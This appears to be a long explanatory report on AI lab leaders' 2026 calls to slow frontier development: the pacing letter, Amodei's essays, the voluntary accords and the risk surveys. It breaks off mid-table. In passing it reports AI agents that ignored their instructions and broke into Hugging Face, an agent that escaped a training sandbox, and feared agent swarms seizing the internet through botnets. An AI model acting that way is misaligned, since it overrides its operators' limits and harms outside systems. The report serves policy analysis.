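At least nine founders of frontier labs or other well-known AI companies signed the pacing letter. Five co-founded Anthropic: Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, and Schulman later helped start the AI lab Thinking Machines. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, were on the list by 30 July. This count includes only people who are well documented as founders, so it may miss founders of smaller companies.

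At least seven of the nine had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the pacing letter shows that they were still worried, but it reveals more about what they now wanted done. In 2023 Amodei and the other lab heads had endorsed a warning but refused to endorse a pause. By July 2026 Amodei was willing to ask the government for tools that could one day slow his own company. He was not yet asking the government to use them, though he called for slower progress that autumn.

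Two founders left comments that help explain their signatures. Schulman wanted to create common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate, and hoped they would start designing ways to do so before the government became involved. Sutskever thought the problem was real and that AI's future power would require unprecedented measures. He warned that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse", according to a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had no product to sell yet, so it had less to lose from a slowdown than Anthropic.

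Altman, Greg Brockman, Demis Hassabis and Daniela Amodei were not among the named signers in akrolsmir's copy of the list from 28 July. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He also said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, so his missing signature is poor evidence that he disagreed. Anthropic endorsed the letter, though Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders, was not listed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and OpenAI contributed even though it had fought with Encode over a subpoena nine months earlier.

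Mark Zuckerberg's absence from the pacing letter is easier to interpret. On the day it appeared, he complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He wanted everyone to have "personal superintelligence", so that a few companies and governments would not control the technology. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter that day, along with more than 60 other Meta employees, and wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Meta had signed the open-weights letter at its launch but declined to comment on the pacing letter.

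### How many employees signed

The number of signatures was 1,134 on 28 July. A copy from 29 July lists 1,171, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 in a post he published that day. The number reached 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, 1,324 on 2 August and 1,386 by September. More than four-fifths of those who had signed by September were on the list on the first day. The organisers must have recruited most of them before publication, as the Future of Life Institute did with the first signers of the pause letter.

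In figures that Mowshowitz quoted, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signers at the three best-represented companies on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
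| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The staff numbers are rough because some employees have no LinkedIn profile and some people leave a former employer on theirs. The larger problem is with the Google figure. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 10,219 can include only part of the company, probably DeepMind and related teams. But the 199 signers could work anywhere at Google, and one was a security officer at Google Cloud.

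Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice, for example when an entry names both Google DeepMind and Google. akrolsmir's list from the same day has 533 signers at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Those figures would lower the percentages only slightly, to 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%.

Despite these errors, Anthropic's employees were almost certainly more likely to sign than OpenAI's. The rates would be equal only if OpenAI had about 3,570 employees, roughly a third of the number on LinkedIn. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI risk. Its chief executive also signed, so employees had less reason to fear that signing would annoy their bosses. Signing was riskier at Google and Meta, which had not endorsed the letter when it appeared.

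A low percentage doesn't mean the other employees opposed the letter. Many may not have seen it on the first day, and the LinkedIn figures include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 percent of the most prominent employees had signed. Concern about the speed of progress was common enough at the labs to produce a thousand signatures, but the signature count doesn't measure what most employees thought.

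### Nate Soares and the soft wording

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter but thought it understated the danger in almost every clause. It begins by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and announce that it could improve commutes but that this isn't guaranteed. He argued that in any other field of engineering, people would close the bridge.

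He also thought that mentioning security measures and oversight made the problem look manageable with ordinary methods. He believed human security would be useless against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that sentence, but replied that many signers would not have signed if the letter had used the word "stop". Some signers' comments support him. One OpenAI employee who was proud to have signed said he was "not in favor of stopping". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good if governments handled it badly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous. Some signers would probably have refused to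 sign Soares's version, though nobody knows how many.

Others would have gone further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought humanity had to slow the race to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The letter's soft wording allowed people with all of these views to sign, so the list of signatories doesn't show how many would support an actual slowdown.

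### Why OpenAI backed both letters

The two letters are compatible as written. The companies asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and the employees asked for tools that governments might use later. Someone who wants today's open models to remain available could also want an emergency brake for much more powerful systems. OpenAI combined the two ideas when it endorsed the pacing letter, saying it hoped to develop the tools with other labs "and the open-source community".

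OpenAI also had practical reasons to support open weights. It sells access to closed models but had released an open-weight model of its own. Two days before the open-weights letter, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as allies in warning Washington about powerful open models, and reported that critics, including Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture. By signing, OpenAI could distance itself from that criticism. The letter's passage on distillation was vague enough that OpenAI could sign and still object to Chinese labs that copied its models.

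Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) concluded that Altman was "trying to occupy both sides". He wanted the government, not any one company, to hold the tools for pacing AI development and decide when to use them. This is a reasonable position for someone who distrusts private control of AI, but it also let OpenAI continue at full speed until the government acted.

Signing the open-weights letter would have done Anthropic little harm and spared it a good deal of criticism. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but refused to sign because he thought its claims about safety might be false. The Next Web noted that he had argued for years that a developer loses control of a frontier model by publishing its weights, so his objection predates Kimi K3. But Anthropic relied on selling closed models throughout those years, so his refusal fits the company's commercial interests as well as his beliefs.

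The two companies differed more clearly over a proposed law in Massachusetts. In late June or early July, Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. On 21 July, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic was therefore asking for duties that would apply to its own models and begin much sooner than any system for pacing AI development.

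OpenAI would find it harder to support both letters if the US government adopted compulsory tests and a powerful open model failed them. The government would then have to choose between restricting open weights and allowing a model it considered dangerous to spread beyond anyone's control. OpenAI said it wanted open models to develop within a "coherent national framework", but had not explained how that framework would work.

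## Lab chiefs call for slower progress, September to December 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees published in July, called for governments to have the means to slow AI development. In September the heads of several labs went further and said development should slow. Over the next three months they signed voluntary agreements in Washington and Paris, faced a lawsuit from chatbot subscribers, and made two proposals for limits on their own work.

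### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him accusing the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

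Coxon added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and his circumstances support him. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry. But a researcher who wanted to advertise Anthropic would hardly have quit two months before he owned any of his shares and accused the company of recklessness.

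He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore good evidence of what some researchers inside the labs believe, but not of any particular misconduct.

Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

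### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that the labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, for two reasons.

Amodei's first concern was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His second concern was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but he thought that more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over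 the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside safety examiners with employee-like access. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

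The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. Without evaluators inside each company, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could tell whether the other was keeping to an agreed slowdown.

#### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei had not signed the 2023 pause letter, and he defended that choice in his essay. He thought the labs would have had no good use for the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that can teach researchers how to build safer ones. He believed that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

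This is a good argument about alignment research, but the pause letter also called for regulators, independent audits and shared safety protocols. Legislators could have begun on all of these without a more capable model to study. Amodei himself wrote in September that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing". That was also true in 2023, and if governments had set up an inspection system then, he would have had less to ask for three years later.

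His argument also makes the timing of a slowdown very important. A lab learns most from its most capable models, which are also the most dangerous to keep running. If his reasoning is right, labs have to slow down once their models are capable enough to be worth studying, but before they become too dangerous to study. Amodei thinks that time is now, but he can't know how soon models will become too dangerous.

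### How far the endorsements went

Sam Altman agreed within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his post that "we need to pace the frontier" and reports that he promised outside evaluators access to OpenAI as well. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis backed the general direction, as did Satya Nadella, who is Microsoft's chief executive but not a founder, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

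Altman's endorsement was the most useful, because he promised to take the one step that Anthropic had already committed to. Musk and Hassabis approved of the idea without making a comparable promise. None of the three said when or by how much his company would slow down. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity. That relationship probably explains little of Musk's endorsement, because two years earlier he had supported SB 1047, which would have bound his own company.

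The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. The claim about open source overstates what Amodei asked for. In July he had rejected a ban on open-weight models, and his three steps concern frontier labs, so a founder who adapts a small open model would notice little change. But the objection has some merit for a company that wants to publish a model as powerful as Anthropic's best. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Such a law would be harder on open developers because they can't withdraw a model after release.

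### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

A joint slowdown can break antitrust law, as several of the July signers had pointed out. If four car makers agreed to delay better brakes by a year, drivers would pay the same for inferior cars. An agreement among labs to slow down has the same form, even if its purpose is safety. But American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, and similar public statements do not by themselves prove a private agreement. The suit therefore looks weak as a response to posts on X, though it would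 be stronger if the labs had agreed on a common schedule.

The labs' leaders disagreed about what to do. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because a lab can hire evaluators or delay a model on its own, but an agreement among labs on how fast to develop AI is legally risky. Without a waiver, Amodei's second step can go little further than shared testing methods and incident reports.

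The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That would be a sensible compromise for talks about safety. For an actual limit on the pace of AI development, the labs would face less antitrust risk if Congress imposed it, since they would then be obeying a law.

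### The White House accord of 29 September

The Trump administration responded with its own agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

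Amodei, Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg all attended, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Huang had opposed Amodei's call seventeen days earlier, and Zuckerberg had complained in July that rival labs talked about little except doom. Both men could join Amodei this time because the accord covered controls and audits rather than speed. Basu summarised Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

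Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so both men could claim it supported their position.

On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, self-policing had already failed at one of the signers. An outside evaluator might have relayed such warnings, but only if the company had let the evaluator see and publish them.

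### The Paris Call of 9 November

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

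The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted outside evaluators at the White House six weeks earlier, so the expense of testing alone does not easily explain their absence from Paris. The shared alerts could be useful, because a lab that learns how a competitor's agents escaped can check its own systems for the same weakness. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when an outsider may test its models. Neither the Paris Call nor the accord obliged any lab to slow down.

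### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with an outline of a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. He had five principles:

1. Labs would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
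2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A lab would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

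The first principle goes beyond most existing rules because it applies before a company releases a model to the public. A law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to the unreleased system involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

The waiting period is the most novel part. If a lab finished a much better model on 1 March, a 60-day rule would bar its researchers from using that model to design the next one until the end of April, though they could study it and test it for faults. They could also keep using the previous model in their research, so progress would continue at roughly its earlier speed during the wait. The rule would prevent only the extra acceleration the new model might bring. Amodei wanted a qualified agency to be able to lengthen the wait substantially.

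He thought no company should let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, but he did not want to forbid all use of AI in AI research. Labs have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, which he regarded as unremarkable. He admitted that the law needs a line between these extremes. He chose a waiting period partly because it is easier to define than a forbidden kind of research, though someone will still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

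Amodei also wanted federal law on AI to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he added that a company that complied with the law should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Both positions go against a large developer's financial interests. A company that wanted safety rules mainly to protect itself would ask for a single national standard and immunity for meeting it.

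### The Altman–Brockman memo

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and gave this as a reason both to keep building smarter AI, which they thought imperative, and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles that Altman and Brockman set out. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never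 build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

Amodei was mainly worried about AI that pursues the wrong aims, and he believed careful work could make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman argued instead that even perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A family, for example, may stop making its own decisions if its adviser is always right and always kind. If that is the danger, better alignment does not remove it, and a permanent limit on capability makes sense.

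They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, on average, has a perplexity of eight, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure the week before and published the company's scores.

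Perplexity is a single number that a lab can calculate early in a model's development with little compute. But it measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is. A lab can make a finished model much more dangerous by training it to use hacking tools, without making it any better at predicting text. Scores are also comparable only if everyone tests on the same text. OpenAI's published record, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), used the company's own code, which competitors can't see. If labs adopt the measure, someone outside the labs will have to choose the test and keep it secure.

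### The two proposals compared

| Question | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What would the rules limit? | Training and use of models whose safety lags behind, and use of new models to build later ones | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people |
| How would anyone know a limit had been reached? | Risk assessments and outside tests | Perplexity, and for the first threshold whether people can still monitor the models |
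| Is there a first figure? | A wait of 60 to 90 days | No |
| Who would make the rules? | Congress | The labs by agreement, with society deciding the eventual limit |
| Who would check? | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What if a lab broke the rules? | The government could block its models | Not specified |

Amodei's proposal is much closer than the OpenAI memo to a bill a legislator could introduce. Downes called the memo "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the idea, but it is a fair description of the text, which proposes a limit without a number, an inspector or a penalty and so does not yet restrict anyone.

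In the memo, Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and the answer might be "not very far". Amodei mostly doesn't address how far AI should ever go. His waiting period and thresholds would affect the speed of progress, but a lab with good enough safeguards could continue indefinitely.

Altman, who had opposed government approval of new models in 2025, now wanted labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, but he did not say a government should judge the proof. Anthropic had asked in July for a power to block releases, and Amodei now wanted that power to cover training too. He also credited OpenAI for its work on perplexity. The two proposals are compatible, since a law could use Amodei's testers and penalties to enforce the thresholds.

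That day, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). He did not publish a plan. Almost any founder could accept the principle behind the pact. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

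### Objections and replies

#### The labs could slow down without permission

Sacks replied that nobody was stopping the lab chiefs from slowing down if they wanted to. This is a fair challenge. The government did not make Anthropic or OpenAI train their next models, and when a founder says that progress is dangerously fast while speeding it up, people may suspect that the warning is insincere.

Altman and Brockman replied, as the employees had in July, that cautious labs would fall behind, and Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He added that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead could spend six weeks on safety and stay ahead, but it would fall behind if it spent six months. Sacks is therefore right about short delays, as the labs conceded by making some, but he has no good answer for long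 ones.

The lawsuit of 18 September also complicates his challenge. The subscribers accused the labs of slowing down together, so a lab chief who takes up the challenge has to do it alone.

#### China would not wait

Amodei took seriously the risk that an American slowdown could let Chinese labs catch up. He wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gave this as one reason for rejecting a pause. He thought the United States had a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it had other ways to restrain China. He backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten controls on chips, and welcomed the White House's new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

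Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a different conclusion from the same facts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead is far shorter than that, so he thought an agreement with China was probably unavoidable. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China it was serious. If negotiations failed, he wanted it to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

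Amodei's figures give Lifland some support. In September he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", but in November he put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A slowdown in democratic countries alone could use up the whole lead and still gain less time than he hoped for. Chip controls might make up the difference by slowing China as well. If they don't, his third step becomes necessary, though he gave it little space in the second essay. Lifland's plan also has a weakness, because China might see an American pause as a chance to overtake, and nobody can test this in advance.

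#### The slowdown is too small

Lifland also estimated how long Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in an AI model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from a computer model whose builders expect AI progress to be very fast.

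The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing is to stop. After reading the second essay, in which Amodei offered a voluntary wait of only 14 days at Anthropic, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and truly dangerous capabilities, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

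Amodei called the 14 days "a first small step" and an experiment, and he wanted the law to require much more. He also rejected the assumption behind the fog comparison. He thinks how dangerous AI is depends on how carefully people build it, so building it carefully can be a substitute for stopping. Häggström and Lifland do not believe anyone yet knows how to do that. They and Amodei disagree more deeply about alignment than about the number of days, and a longer waiting period would not settle that disagreement.

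#### Who chooses the evaluators?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but less authority. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank can't remove one it dislikes. Anthropic invited its evaluators and can end the arrangement until a law protects them. Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it.

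METR, a research organisation that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, showed that outsiders can report unwelcome facts when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published an account damaging to OpenAI. But that was one investigation after a public scandal, and an embedded evaluator would have to report problems that nobody outside the lab knew about yet. Amodei's legislative proposal would partly address this by making access compulsory and letting agencies license the testers. It would be stronger if the labs also had no say in choosing the testers.

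#### Governments should set the standards

Many campaigners want governments, not companies, to decide what is safe. They see the White House accord as an example of the wrong approach. They distrust even the most cautious-sounding lab, which a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called unsafe. For similar reasons, Lifland supported giving government the power to block models. He expected the decisions to be hard and disputed because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he preferred this to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

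On this point Amodei mostly agrees with his critics, since he wants the law to require tests, evaluators and waiting periods. The objection applies more to Altman and Brockman, because they addressed their proposal to other labs.

Governments can misuse the power to block training, however, as Anthropic has reason to know from its dispute with the Pentagon. It would give them a stronger threat in the next contract dispute. Amodei asked for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. He wanted the government to have this power even though the administration had tried to cut off his company's customers, which is fairly strong evidence that he takes the danger seriously.

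### What the labs promised and what they did

| Company | Measure | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Work has begun |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model moved from November to January at the earliest | Under way |
| Anthropic | Technical staff moved from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards | Dozens moved, over 100 more moving |
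| Anthropic | No general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | In force |
| Anthropic | 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Promised as an experiment |
| OpenAI | Pause in training and testing its most capable models | Done in September |
| OpenAI | Access for outside evaluators | Promised on 12 September |
| OpenAI | Limits on superintelligence | Proposed, with no first limit |
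| Six signers of the White House accord | Outside evaluators and board oversight | Promised voluntarily |

Amodei said no incident had caused Anthropic's six-week delay. He wanted to use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve alignment, and said he might extend it. OpenAI, by contrast, paused in September because an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Most of the details about Anthropic come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

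The six-week delay is Anthropic's clearest sacrifice, because its competitors did not have to match it. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, and then put the improvements into the model. For this reason Lifland estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thought that a 14-day wait repeated for every model would push them back by about two to four weeks. Moving more than a hundred people, including some of the company's most senior leaders, out of capability work may be a bigger sacrifice than either wait, though outsiders can't measure what those people would have achieved.

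Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the delay to hurt the company.

The pause in releases may also have a less flattering explanation. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, according to reporting cited by VandeHei and Allen. If so, Anthropic may have had little choice about its release schedule, and it deserves more credit for delaying a model that did not yet exist than for pausing releases.

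### The law in early December 2026

VandeHei and Allen wrote that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Congress had not enacted his principles or any other requirement that frontier labs test their models, let evaluators in or slow down.

The duties in force came from earlier laws, mainly California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had passed but would not take effect until January. None of these laws limits how fast a lab may improve its models or requires it to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

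## How founders' views of the risk differ from academics'

Founders and academics disagree about several separate questions: how soon very capable AI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, which harms matter most, and whether companies will build it safely. Someone can agree with most founders on one of these and with most academics on another. Both groups include well-known people who are worried about AI risk and others who are calm about it.

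### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a one-sentence statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supported doing so. The proposed prohibition had no end date, and one signer, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause that the institute had asked for in 2023.

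The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It named two AI company executives among them, Peng Zhang and Emad Mostaque. Mostaque had signed both 2023 letters, but he had since left Stability AI, the company that made him well known.

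Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign. None of them gave a widely reported reason, but other statements by Hassabis and Amodei suggest some. Hassabis's objections to the pause letter apply even more strongly to a prohibition without an end date, and Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first is another likely reason.

Altman's absence from the 2025 statement is harder to explain by his later views, because his November 2026 memo with Greg Brockman also made further progress conditional on safeguards. Russell similarly wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Both men wanted proof of safety first, but they differed on who should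 judge it. Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to the labs, while the signers wanted agreement among scientists and the public. Bengio said the public needed "a much stronger say" in such decisions, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

Unlike the professors, the lab heads would have had to give up their companies' main project. That probably explains who signed better than any difference in how dangerous the two groups think superintelligence is, since Hinton, Bengio and Altman had all signed the extinction statement two years earlier.

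### What AI researchers say in surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from late 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

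The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2, the same as in the survey. Journalists can therefore make researchers look calm or worried by choosing which average to quote. AI Impacts also asked about extinction in other ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that, depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

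Many people who publish at AI conferences work for companies, including the frontier labs, so these researchers were not all academics. Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to. The survey is still the standard comparison, though it predates the AI agents that caused the incidents of 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of the same 1,321 researchers.

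More recent surveys of researchers are much smaller. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Of these experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as more resources or protection from being switched off.

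Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Founders who warn about extinction might see this as support for their view, since some unconcerned researchers may not have considered the arguments. Alternatively, researchers who find the arguments weak at first sight may not bother to learn the vocabulary. A single survey can't separate these explanations. That would require teaching the arguments to a random sample of researchers and surveying them again some months later.

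Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a survey of people attending a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. Slight changes to the wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that people who attend such an event are already worried about the risk.

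### The founders' own numbers

Founders have mostly given their estimates in interviews. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the figures that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned at about 10 to 25 percent. Altman's place in that range is the least certain, because he has usually avoided giving a number. Here are some of the best-known estimates, with the researchers' median and an online forecast for comparison:

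| Who | When | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | Late 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline |
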